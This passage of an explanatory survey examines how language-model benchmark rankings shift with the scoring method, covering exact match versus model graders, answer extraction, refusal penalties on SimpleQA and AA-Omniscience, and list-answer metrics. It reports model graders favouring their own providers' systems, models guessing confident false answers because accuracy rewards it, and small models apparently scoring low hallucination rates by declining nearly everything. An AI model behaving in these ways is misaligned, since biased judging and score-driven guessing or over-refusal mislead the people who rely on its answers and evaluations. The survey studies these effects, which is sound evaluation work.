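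The last column, the exact-match score divided by the grader's score, explains most of this. About three fifths of Gemma 2 27B's accepted answers use the reference's wording, compared with less than a fifth of Qwen 2 72B's. Mixtral matched exactly on about one question in a thousand, although the Qwen grader accepted 61% of its answers. In three of the four model families, the larger model is less likely than the smaller one to phrase a right answer like the reference. As a result, Qwen 2 7B beats a model ten times its size on exact match but trails it by 30 points under the grader.

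Sampling noise can't explain all of these reversals. Gemma 2 27B leads Llama 3.1 70B by 11.4 points on exact match and trails it by 8.0 under the Qwen grader. With 1,018 questions, the 95% margin is at most 5.5 points for the first difference and 4.0 for the second, however the two models' errors overlap. Both leads are therefore larger than chance would explain, which wasn't true of any reversal on the Japanese financial test. The reversal between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2 72B is less certain because they are only 3 points apart under the grader.

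A model grader can also be wrong, and how often depends on the type of answer. The Qwen grader's correlation with the human grades was 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations. When a question asked which profession two people shared and the reference answer was "actor", the Qwen grader accepted a list of five professions that the human grader rejected. Nearly three quarters of the DROP questions have numerical answers, so the grader's ranking is probably more reliable on DROP than on the other tests.

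On Quoref the change is smaller. Llama 3.1 70B is first under both exact match and the Qwen grader, but tau is only 0.50, mainly because Mixtral and Qwen 2 72B rise under the grader. The three graders disagree about Mistral 7B, which the Llama grader ranks sixth and the other two rank last.

### Newer models

Ho and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might follow a requested format better, which would reduce the problem. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open models, including the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 families, on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A program then extracted the answers from the stored outputs and compared them with the references, using exact match for multiple choice, word overlap for questions about a passage and a formula checker for mathematics.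 They also had Nemotron-Super-v1.5 grade the same outputs. Its grades agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments.

This table shows how the program's scores and rankings differ from the grader's for four of the models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Questions on a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 points, down 17.6 places | −25.1, down 1.1 | −10.3, up 2.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2, up 3.5 | −20.2, up 7.0 | −12.0, up 1.0 |
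| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3, up 6.2 | −30.8, down 1.5 | −11.8, down 0.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1, up 1.3 | −18.4, up 6.5 | −30.4, down 13.3 |

The changes in rank are averages over the benchmarks of each kind. On passage questions, every model in the table loses 18 points or more, but no model moves more than seven places, because the others lose a lot too. On multiple choice, some models lose almost nothing and others more than 20 points, so Qwen-3 32B falls about 18 places out of 36. Gemma-3 4B climbs six places even though its score barely changes.

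Models also lose points at different steps. In nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's multiple-choice losses, the program finds a final answer that does not match the reference. Llama-3 70B loses 29 of its 30 points in mathematics because the program can't find a final answer in the requested format.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) evaluates ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In one re-scoring of stored outputs, the security model Primus-Merged got 0.3% on exact match and 80.0% on prefix match, which checks only how the output begins. Extraction and matching rules changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median change was 1.3 points. A ranking can therefore look stable for most models while badly misplacing one.

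Their largest changes in rank came when they ran the models again with standardized prompts, length limits and scoring on all eight benchmarks. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of bootstrap samples, so sampling noise isn't the cause. But several parts of the test changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the movement is due to the metric. Changing the metric couldn't have fixed a setup error in one benchmark, where the length limit was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's provider accepted, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3% instead of 81.4%.

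### Where string metrics give nearly the right order

Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, found that metrics based on matching text can rank systems well even if they judge single answers badly. The questions concern local facts about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, such as the name of a singer or a cave. Two native speakers graded each stored answer, and the researchers compared these grades with several automatic scores. They tested chrF, which rewards shared character sequences, and ROUGE-L, which rewards shared word sequences, but not exact match.

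| | chrF | ROUGE-L | Model grader (Llama 3.3 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, text questions | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Ranking of systems, text questions | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Single answers, picture questions | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Ranking of systems, picture questions | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The entries are correlations with the human grades, and the two kinds of row use different formulas, so only large differences between them matter. String metrics agree with human grades more closely on systems than on single answers because many of their errors cancel out. If chrF undervalues one right answer in three for every model, the average scores still rank the models correctly. Libovický and colleagues also point to the answers, which are mostly short names with few alternative wordings.

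The result is weaker evidence about other tests than it looks. The text ranking covers at most five models, and the best often leads by 15 to 20 points, so even a crude metric would identify it. On the picture questions, where all the models do worse, the chrF ranking agrees much less with the human ranking.

In *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real estate, exact match and a model grader agree almost completely. Their scores for the final answers of four models differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. The closest two models are 2.8 points apart, so by Lu and colleagues' condition the ranking can't change. Where the two scores disagreed, the grader was often wrong. It rejected correct lists that were in a different order, and for "how many" questions it accepted a list of the items in place of a number. The researchers therefore kept exact match, which is reasonable for a test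 whose answers are precise and come in a fixed form. This suggests that exact match is safest when the task leaves little freedom of wording.

Improving answer extraction can also leave a ranking almost unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a benchmark collection that had counted a Korean answer as wrong if the program couldn't extract it. Its developers then re-scored the stored outputs with a better program that recognized Korean phrases such as "the correct answer is B". Rankings within each category of question stayed nearly the same, and most of the small differences came from one model, Gemma-3-4B-IT.

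### Changing the grader

Replacing exact match with a model grader removes one source of error but introduces another, because different graders can judge the same response differently. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much the choice of grader affects a ranking, and registered their predictions before collecting the results. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' responses to a request and vote for the better one. Five model graders chose the better response from the same stored pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Han and Kim computed a ranking of the nine systems from each grader's choices and compared it with the ranking from the human votes.

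| Grader | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in a different order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Majority of all five | 0.778 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 for the five graders, but it was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.556 to 0.722. Leaving out GPT-6 Luna raises it only to 0.778. The registered plan had included a sixth grader, which they dropped after seeing the results of the three Anthropic models. They disclose this and give a logistical reason.

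The two larger Anthropic models agree less with the voters than the small Haiku does, but Haiku isn't necessarily the better judge of quality, because the reference is one vote by one user, who may have preferred the worse response. The human ranking is also uncertain. In 10 of the 33 pairs of systems compared directly, the human votes show no significant preference, so even an ideal grader could put some systems in a different order. With only nine systems, Han and Kim couldn't rule out from the rankings alone that each grader's disagreements were random. But there was a pattern by provider. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored systems from their own providers more than the voters did, and Luna favored Anthropic's.

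A common check is to repeat a comparison with a grader from another company. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the human conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, and requiring both to agree gave the same 22. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree gave a conclusion for only 8 pairs, and 7 of those matched the human preference. Without human votes, someone couldn't tell which of these two situations applied.

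Han and Kim's graders had no reference answer, because Chatbot Arena requests often have no single right response. Grading against a reference is easier. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured the difference on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They used Scott's pi, a measure of agreement beyond chance similar to Cohen's kappa. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it graded solutions without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. Chandak and colleagues also ranked 17 models on written answers using three different graders, all given the references, and the rankings were highly stable.

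Even with a reference answer, though, some model graders are unreliable, especially in languages they handle less well. In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) had native Telugu speakers rate 400 stored answers to factual questions. Rank correlation with their ratings was 0.37 for exact match and 0.49 for token F1, close to what Ho and colleagues found in English. Among model graders, it was 0.86 for Gemini, 0.81 for Gemma-3 12B and 0.57 for Gemma-3 4B. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma-3 12B for 2,001 answers, 46% of the scores went down and 21% went up. In one case Gemma gave "March 23" the lowest score because the reference spelled the number out. Model graders are supposed to avoid this error, which favors models whose wording is closer to the reference, as exact match does.

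Some 2026 benchmarks treat the grader as part of the metric and fix it in advance. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which tests questions about long documents, specifies one grading model, its settings and the form of its verdict. The grader is given the reference but not the document, so it can't overrule the reference from its own reading. The same system scores higher than under the old metric, mostly on lists and free text, so the developers warn against comparing new results with published ones. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) scores short answers by the majority verdict of three graders from different companies. Badshah and Sajjad found that two graders, with a third to break ties, agreed with people better than single graders did. In Han and Kim's study, where the graders had no references, the majority of five was worse than the best single grader.

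### Multiple choice: getting a letter out of the model

Even on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the answer is a letter, evaluators have to choose between searching the model's text for its answer and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options.

*ABCD* (2026), a study of the ten-option test MMLU-Pro, first searched each model's outputs for the words "answer is". For most models, this found an answer in over 95% of outputs. For two DeepSeek models, it found one in only 70% to 80%, mainly because they left out spaces. When the first search failed, the researchers tried looser patterns, and if those failed too, they chose an answer at random. If they had used only the first pattern and counted failures as wrong, a model that answered 80% of questions correctly but had 25% failed extractions would have scored about 60%.

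Leaving failed extractions out of the count can be worse. On one task, Berriche and colleagues found that only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 outputs had a readable answer. Both were right, so the benchmark's rule gave the model 100%, compared with 0.2% when all the questions are counted. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* never counts an unreadable multiple-choice answer as wrong, but it first sends such outputs to a model grader to reduce exclusions. It also records how it scored each item, so readers can separate strict scores from those that relied on the grader.

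The best-known case of rankings changing with the scoring rule dates from 2023, when Hugging Face investigated why LLaMA models scored far lower on its leaderboard than in their developers' paper. The three implementations of MMLU that it compared gave these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Probability of each letter (original code) | Letter the model writes (HELM) | Probability of each full option (leaderboard) |
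|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B leads LLaMA 65B by 3.9 points under the leaderboard's scoring rule but trails it by 7.8 under the original rule. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so chance would explain a difference of only about a point. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.64, but three of the five swapped pairs involve Falcon 7B, which scores about the 25% expected from guessing under the original rule. The two rules based on answer letters have a tau of 0.86 and differ only in how they order the three weakest models.

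Each implementation required a new run with a slightly different prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. The leaderboard's version, for example, left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The comparison is also out of date, because the developers of the evaluation software soon changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began re-running all the leaderboard's models.

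A year later, Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, kept the prompt design the same and varied only the scoring. They tested Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on four multiple-choice sets. One rule compared the probabilities of the answer letters, and three compared the probabilities of the full options. The simplest of the three adds up the logarithms of the word probabilities. Each logarithm is negative, so this rule tends to favor options with fewer words. The other two divide the total by the option's length, measured in word pieces or in characters.

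Scores varied widely with the scoring rule. Llama 2 70B got between 64.8% and 83.8% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and between 25.1% and 50.8% on medical exam questions. The order of the models hardly changed, probably largely because they differ widely in skill. Four models on four test sets make 24 pairs, and only two of those pairs change order under any rule. The two smaller Llama models swap places on the medical questions, where they are 0.4 points apart under the letter rule. On OpenBookQA, Mistral-7B leads Llama 2 70B by 64.6% to 61.2% under the letter rule, although the paper's text describes the larger model as best throughout. That set has only 500 questions, so chance could explain the 3.4-point lead.

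Newer models can still change places by large margins when the scoring method changes. On RedSage-Bench, a security test with 30,000 questions, Berriche and colleagues gave Gemma-4 45.7% and Qwen3.6 85.9% when they extracted answers from the models' text. When they compared probabilities instead, Gemma-4 got 86.6% and Qwen3.6 got 59.2%. Comparing probabilities requires separate queries to the model, so this isn't a re-scoring of stored text. It also gives a model no opportunity to reason before it answers, which may be why Qwen3.6 scores lower with this method.

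Chandak and colleagues removed the options. They asked 17 models the questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had a model grader compare the written answers with the correct option. One of their objections to multiple choice is that the options give clues. A small model they trained to pick the right option without seeing the question got 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%. On MATH, Scott's pi between a model's multiple-choice results and the correctness of its written answers was only 0.26. Most of the disagreements were problems it got right only when it could see the options.

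The rankings changed too, in some cases by a statistically significant amount. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher without the answer options. Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs ranked lower on MMLU-Pro, and Llama-4 Scout ranked lower on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points across the models, and the best of them scored about 60%.

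These are new outputs on a harder task, so the study is closer to a comparison of two tests than of two metrics. Many multiple-choice questions also make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two people considered specific enough and that had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The GPQA-Diamond ranking uses 126 questions. If two models differ on a quarter of those, a comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more, so many of the smaller moves in that ranking could be noise.

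## Factual-recall tests: accuracy and precision when a model may decline to answer

A grader that marks every answer right or wrong counts "I don't know" as wrong. Tests of factual recall often count such replies separately, because a model that admits ignorance usually does less harm than one that invents a date. Accuracy and micro precision are equal when a model answers every question but not when it declines some, so the two can rank models differently.

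*SimpleQA*, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind. A model grader compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, as when a model says it doesn't know.

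Every question has an answer, so accuracy on SimpleQA is also recall. The F-score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (correct over attempted), which simplifies to

F = 2 × correct / (attempted questions + all questions)

### A reversal between two OpenAI models

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the three grades on SimpleQA for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two rows of this table are derived from these grades.

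| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Incorrect | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Correct over attempted | 24/99 = 24% | 22/48 = 46% |
| F-score | 48/199 = 0.24 | 44/148 = 0.30 |

o4-mini leads on accuracy, while gpt-5-thinking-mini leads on precision and the F-score. Another scoring rule gives one point for a right answer, zero for a refusal and −k for a wrong answer. Under this rule o4-mini scores 24 − 75k and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k, so gpt-5-thinking-mini leads once k exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

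In this reversal, the evidence for the gap in wrong answers is stronger than the evidence for o4-mini's lead in accuracy. SimpleQA has about 4,300 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points on the difference in accuracy if we treat the two accuracies as independent. The 2-point lead is barely outside that margin, and because the published figures are rounded, the true lead could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. The 49-point gap in wrong answers is far too large to be due to chance. The accuracy lead is also weak evidence of which model knows more. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the questions it declined and got 4% of them right, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy.

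Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published results, lists seven OpenAI models that answered without web access. Its figures for the two models above match OpenAI's. The first two columns below come from the page, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Correct over attempted, % | F-score | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
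| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 58 | 0.56 | 15 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 54 | 0.54 | 8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 49 | 0.48 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 46 | 0.45 | −8 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 24 | 0.24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 46 | 0.30 | −4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 26 | 0.15 | −20 |

Kendall's tau between the ranking by accuracy and the other rankings is 0.90 for the F-score, 0.76 for precision and 0.71 for correct minus wrong. It is only 0.05 for the ranking by fewest wrong answers, which is therefore almost unrelated to the ranking by accuracy. Every change in order involves gpt-5-thinking-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano, which decline more than half of the questions. The other five models decline at most 7%, and all five rankings put them in the same order. These scores can rank two models differently only if the models decline at different rates, because at equal rates the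 model with more correct answers also has fewer wrong ones.

### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that declining to answer is never the best choice on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero. OpenAI's article about the paper gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. Each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions, guessing scores better than saying "I don't know".

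Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, use grading that rewards guessing as their main score. The exception was WildBench, where a model grader scores replies from 1 to 10, but a refusal may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. They conclude that a few extra tests for hallucination (confident false statements) can't outweigh many mainstream ones that reward guessing.

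The proof concerns a test-taker that maximizes its expected score. It can't settle whether models guess because developers pursue high benchmark scores, which is an empirical question. The SimpleQA figures are compatible with that explanation, but o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differ in many other ways.

The same reasoning shows how much guessing each of the other scores rewards. Suppose a model has probability q of correctly answering a question it would otherwise decline.

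| Score | A guess raises the expected score if q is above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F-score | half the current F-score | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Correct − k × wrong | k/(1 + k) | 0.50 at k = 1 | 0.50 at k = 1 |
| Correct over attempted | the current precision | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The F-score therefore discourages only poor guesses, and a weaker model can raise its score with guesses that are less likely to be correct. Precision can instead reward declining too often, since a model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest has a precision of 100%.

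Kalai and colleagues propose to keep the mainstream benchmarks and add a sentence to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of an answer is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 90% gives 9. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some national exams, such as India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind and told candidates about them.

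### Two objections to a penalty

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer is arbitrary, and it can change which model ranks first. Kalai and colleagues largely concede this. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the question, the application and the user, so they accept confidence thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Their main concern is that the test states the threshold. If it does, one model can be best at every threshold, because a model with well-calibrated confidence can adjust when it answers. If it doesn't, a model that does well under one penalty may do badly under another, and no model is best in general unless it is always right.

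The other objection is that refusals also inconvenience users. A doctor who gets "I don't know" to half of her questions has to look the answers up elsewhere, but the usual formula gives refusals 0 points. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, a program that declines every question scores 0, higher than both o4-mini (−51) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (−4).

Charging for refusals is easy. If each one costs d points, the score is

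correct − k × wrong − d × declined

The shares of correct, wrong and refused answers add up to 1, so deducting k points for a wrong answer and d for a refusal ranks models exactly as a penalty of (k − d)/(1 + d) for wrong answers alone would. With a deduction of 1 point for a wrong answer and a quarter of a point for a refusal, the equivalent penalty is 0.6. If a refusal loses as many points as a wrong answer, the equivalent penalty is zero and the ranking is the one by accuracy. Ranking by accuracy therefore treats refusals as being as bad as errors, which is hard to defend for most uses.

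### The Omniscience index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, reports accuracy and errors separately for current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version of its test, which has 6,000 questions in 42 subjects from law to software engineering. The prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than a wrong answer. A model grader with access to the reference answers sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The test has three main scores:

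- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The Omniscience Index, which the company now calls the net score, is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions. This is a penalty of 1 point, and it builds on a suggestion by SimpleQA's developers.
- The hallucination rate is incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted), the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer.

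In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index. Jackson and colleagues give the accuracies below, the index for Claude 4.1 Opus and the hallucination rates for the other three models. We calculated the remaining figures by applying the definitions to these rounded numbers, so they are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of all questions | Index |
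|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but has a higher index. With 6,000 questions, none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance, but they depend on the penalty for wrong answers. As the penalty rises, Claude 4.1 Opus overtakes GPT-5 at about 0.2 and Grok 4 at about 0.4, while Claude 4.5 Haiku overtakes GPT-5 only at about 0.8. If the penalty is a quarter of the value of a right answer, Grok 4 ranks first, Claude 4.1 Opus a very close second and GPT-5 third.

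Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined everything would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a rare case, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

Within days, Gemini 3 Pro took first place on both accuracy and the index. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the model's lead was much smaller on the index than on accuracy, because its hallucination rate was 88%.

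In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two lower settings of the same model take second and third place on both lists, so the penalty in the net score no longer changes the order at the top.

Ranking the models by hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, does change the order. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it gets about 12% of all the questions wrong, which gives it a rate of roughly 57%. Even so, about 87% of the answers it gives are right. The rate leaves out correct answers, so a model that knew every fact but one, and guessed at that one, could have a rate of 100%.

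A low rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion parameters, ranks third, at 8%. In an earlier 2026 list from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5 led on accuracy and on the index. Such small models probably get low rates by declining almost every question. The term "hallucination rate" also has more than one definition. Wizwand uses it for the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, which gives o4-mini a rate of 75% on SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis's definition gives 75/76, or 99%.

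Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the overall score and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that declined every question would get 5 of these 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

### Willingness to decline depends on the prompt

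Readers can apply any penalty afterwards to published counts of right, wrong and declined answers, but they can't tell from those counts how a model would behave if it were told the penalty in advance.

A penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%, would reverse the order of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon by a wide margin. Carbon at its medium setting isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score can't be much above 64. Given its hallucination rate, it therefore answers at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. With the 9-point penalty, Fable 5.2's published counts would give it about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon would score above zero as long as it answers more than about a quarter of the questions correctly.

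But Fable 5.2 gave those answers under a prompt instructing it to be confident. Jackson and colleagues' description of the prompt gives no confidence threshold, so each model has to interpret "confident" for itself. If the prompt had set the threshold at 90%, Fable 5.2 might have declined most of the questions it got wrong and kept most of its right answers, or it might have ignored the instruction. The published results are compatible with either.

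Giving every model the same prompt is fair in one sense, but it measures each model at only one level of willingness to answer. That willingness works much like a classifier's cut-off, except that a prompt, a reasoning setting or further training changes it. A single prompt can therefore make one model look inherently more cautious than another, even if a different prompt would reverse their order. To separate knowledge from caution, a tester would have to run each model several times with different stated thresholds and compare the shares of right and wrong answers at each one. If one model gave more right answers than another at every error rate, no penalty for wrong answers would reverse their order.

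### Lists with several right answers

A model can also hold back on part of an answer, by leaving an uncertain name off a list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, tested 34 models in 42 configurations on 9,045 questions that each require a list of 3 to 10 elements, such as the films that won an award between two dates. Their main score comes from four steps:

1. A program extracts the numbered elements from the model's list and from the reference list.
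2. It measures the word overlap between each element of one list and each element of the other, then pairs them one to one so that the total overlap is as high as possible.
3. A model grader marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Any element in the model's list that has no partner counts as incorrect.
4. Precision is the number of correct elements divided by the length of the model's list, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference list. The program computes F1 from these two for each question and averages it over the questions.

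In one example, four films won a South African award. The model names three of them and adds one that was only nominated, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. In another, the reference lists four nominated works by the singer Dua Lipa and the model names two of them, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

F1 would reward a guess here as well. Adding a third work to the Dua Lipa list raises its expected F1 if the guess has more than a one in three chance of being right, a threshold equal to half the current F1. The prompt also encourages guessing by stating that every answer has at least 3 elements. The benchmark gives no credit for declining a question.

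Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also publish separate figures for recall and precision, but they compute these by simple text matching, without the grader. Recall is the share of reference elements that appear anywhere in the model's reply, and precision is the share of the model's listed elements that match the reference. These are six of the configurations, all with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 with model grader |
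|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 63.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.8 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2 | 50.8 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 | 52.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.9 | 52.1 | 36.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap ranks between recall and precision, but they are practically tied on recall, so only the 5.9-point gap in precision is meaningful. The reversal is clearer for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which leads GPT-5.4 mini by 4.9 points on recall but trails it by 14.0 on precision. With 9,045 questions, each scored between 0 and 1, the 95% margin of error on a difference is at most about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain either of those gaps.

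Across 16 configurations that range from the strongest to some of the weakest, most of the ranking survives a change from recall to precision. The two metrics order 15 of the 120 pairs differently, which gives a tau of 0.75. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounts for 8 of those 15 pairs because it ranks third on recall and eleventh on precision. Without it, tau is 0.87.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's low precision comes partly from the format of its answers. For simple questions, which call for a flat list, only 3.8% of its output had the right structure, compared with 92.7% for questions that also ask for details about each element. It probably adds details even when the question doesn't ask for them, and the text-matching program counts these as errors because it checks every detail against the reference. On the questions that do ask for details, it ranks seventh of the 16 on precision instead of eleventh,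 and still third on recall. The model grader can accept a right name with extra information attached, which may be why Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite keeps third place on F1.

Extended reasoning also affects rank, raising GPT-5.4 mini's F1 from 27.0 to 36.2 and moving it from 15th to 7th among the 42 configurations. The Gemini 3 models can't run without extended reasoning, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at the low level, Gemini 3 Flash at high and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at minimal. Comparing two of these models therefore also compares two settings, and changing the setting can move a model further in the ranking than switching from recall to precision does.

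## Leaderboards and surveys of papers: what a single score leaves out

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran published recall and precision alongside F1, so readers can see how the ranking of their models depends on the metric. Most researchers publish one metric and give no reason for choosing it.

### Which metrics researchers report

Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, studied 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark data sets from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine learning papers. Accuracy appeared on 38% of the data sets, precision on 16% and some form of F-measure on 13%. Researchers had reported only one metric on 77.2% of the data sets. Of the data sets with an accuracy score, 83.1% had no other metric. The site's contributors had used 812 different names for metrics, including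 63 for F1. Blagec and colleagues reduced the 812 names to 187 distinct metrics.

That count predates most of today's language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

| Scoring method | Used at all | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Matching with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
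| Model grader | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

"Exact matching" here probably includes comparing answer letters on multiple-choice tests, a format that 40.0% of the benchmarks used at least in part. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In the other 84%, a reader can't easily tell whether a higher-scoring system is really better. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52.

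Opitz examined how 42 overview papers from recent SemEval classification contests justified their choice of metric. Thirty-one (73.8%) gave no argument or only a stock phrase such as "As is standard". Six gave a weak argument, typically that the classes were uneven, without explaining how the metric would help. The other five gave a sensible argument, which is 11.9%, although Opitz prints 10.9%. Ten of the 42 papers (23.8%) gave a formula for the metric. The most common metric was macro F1, which has two formulas, so a paper without a formula may leave readers unsure how the organisers computed the ranking.

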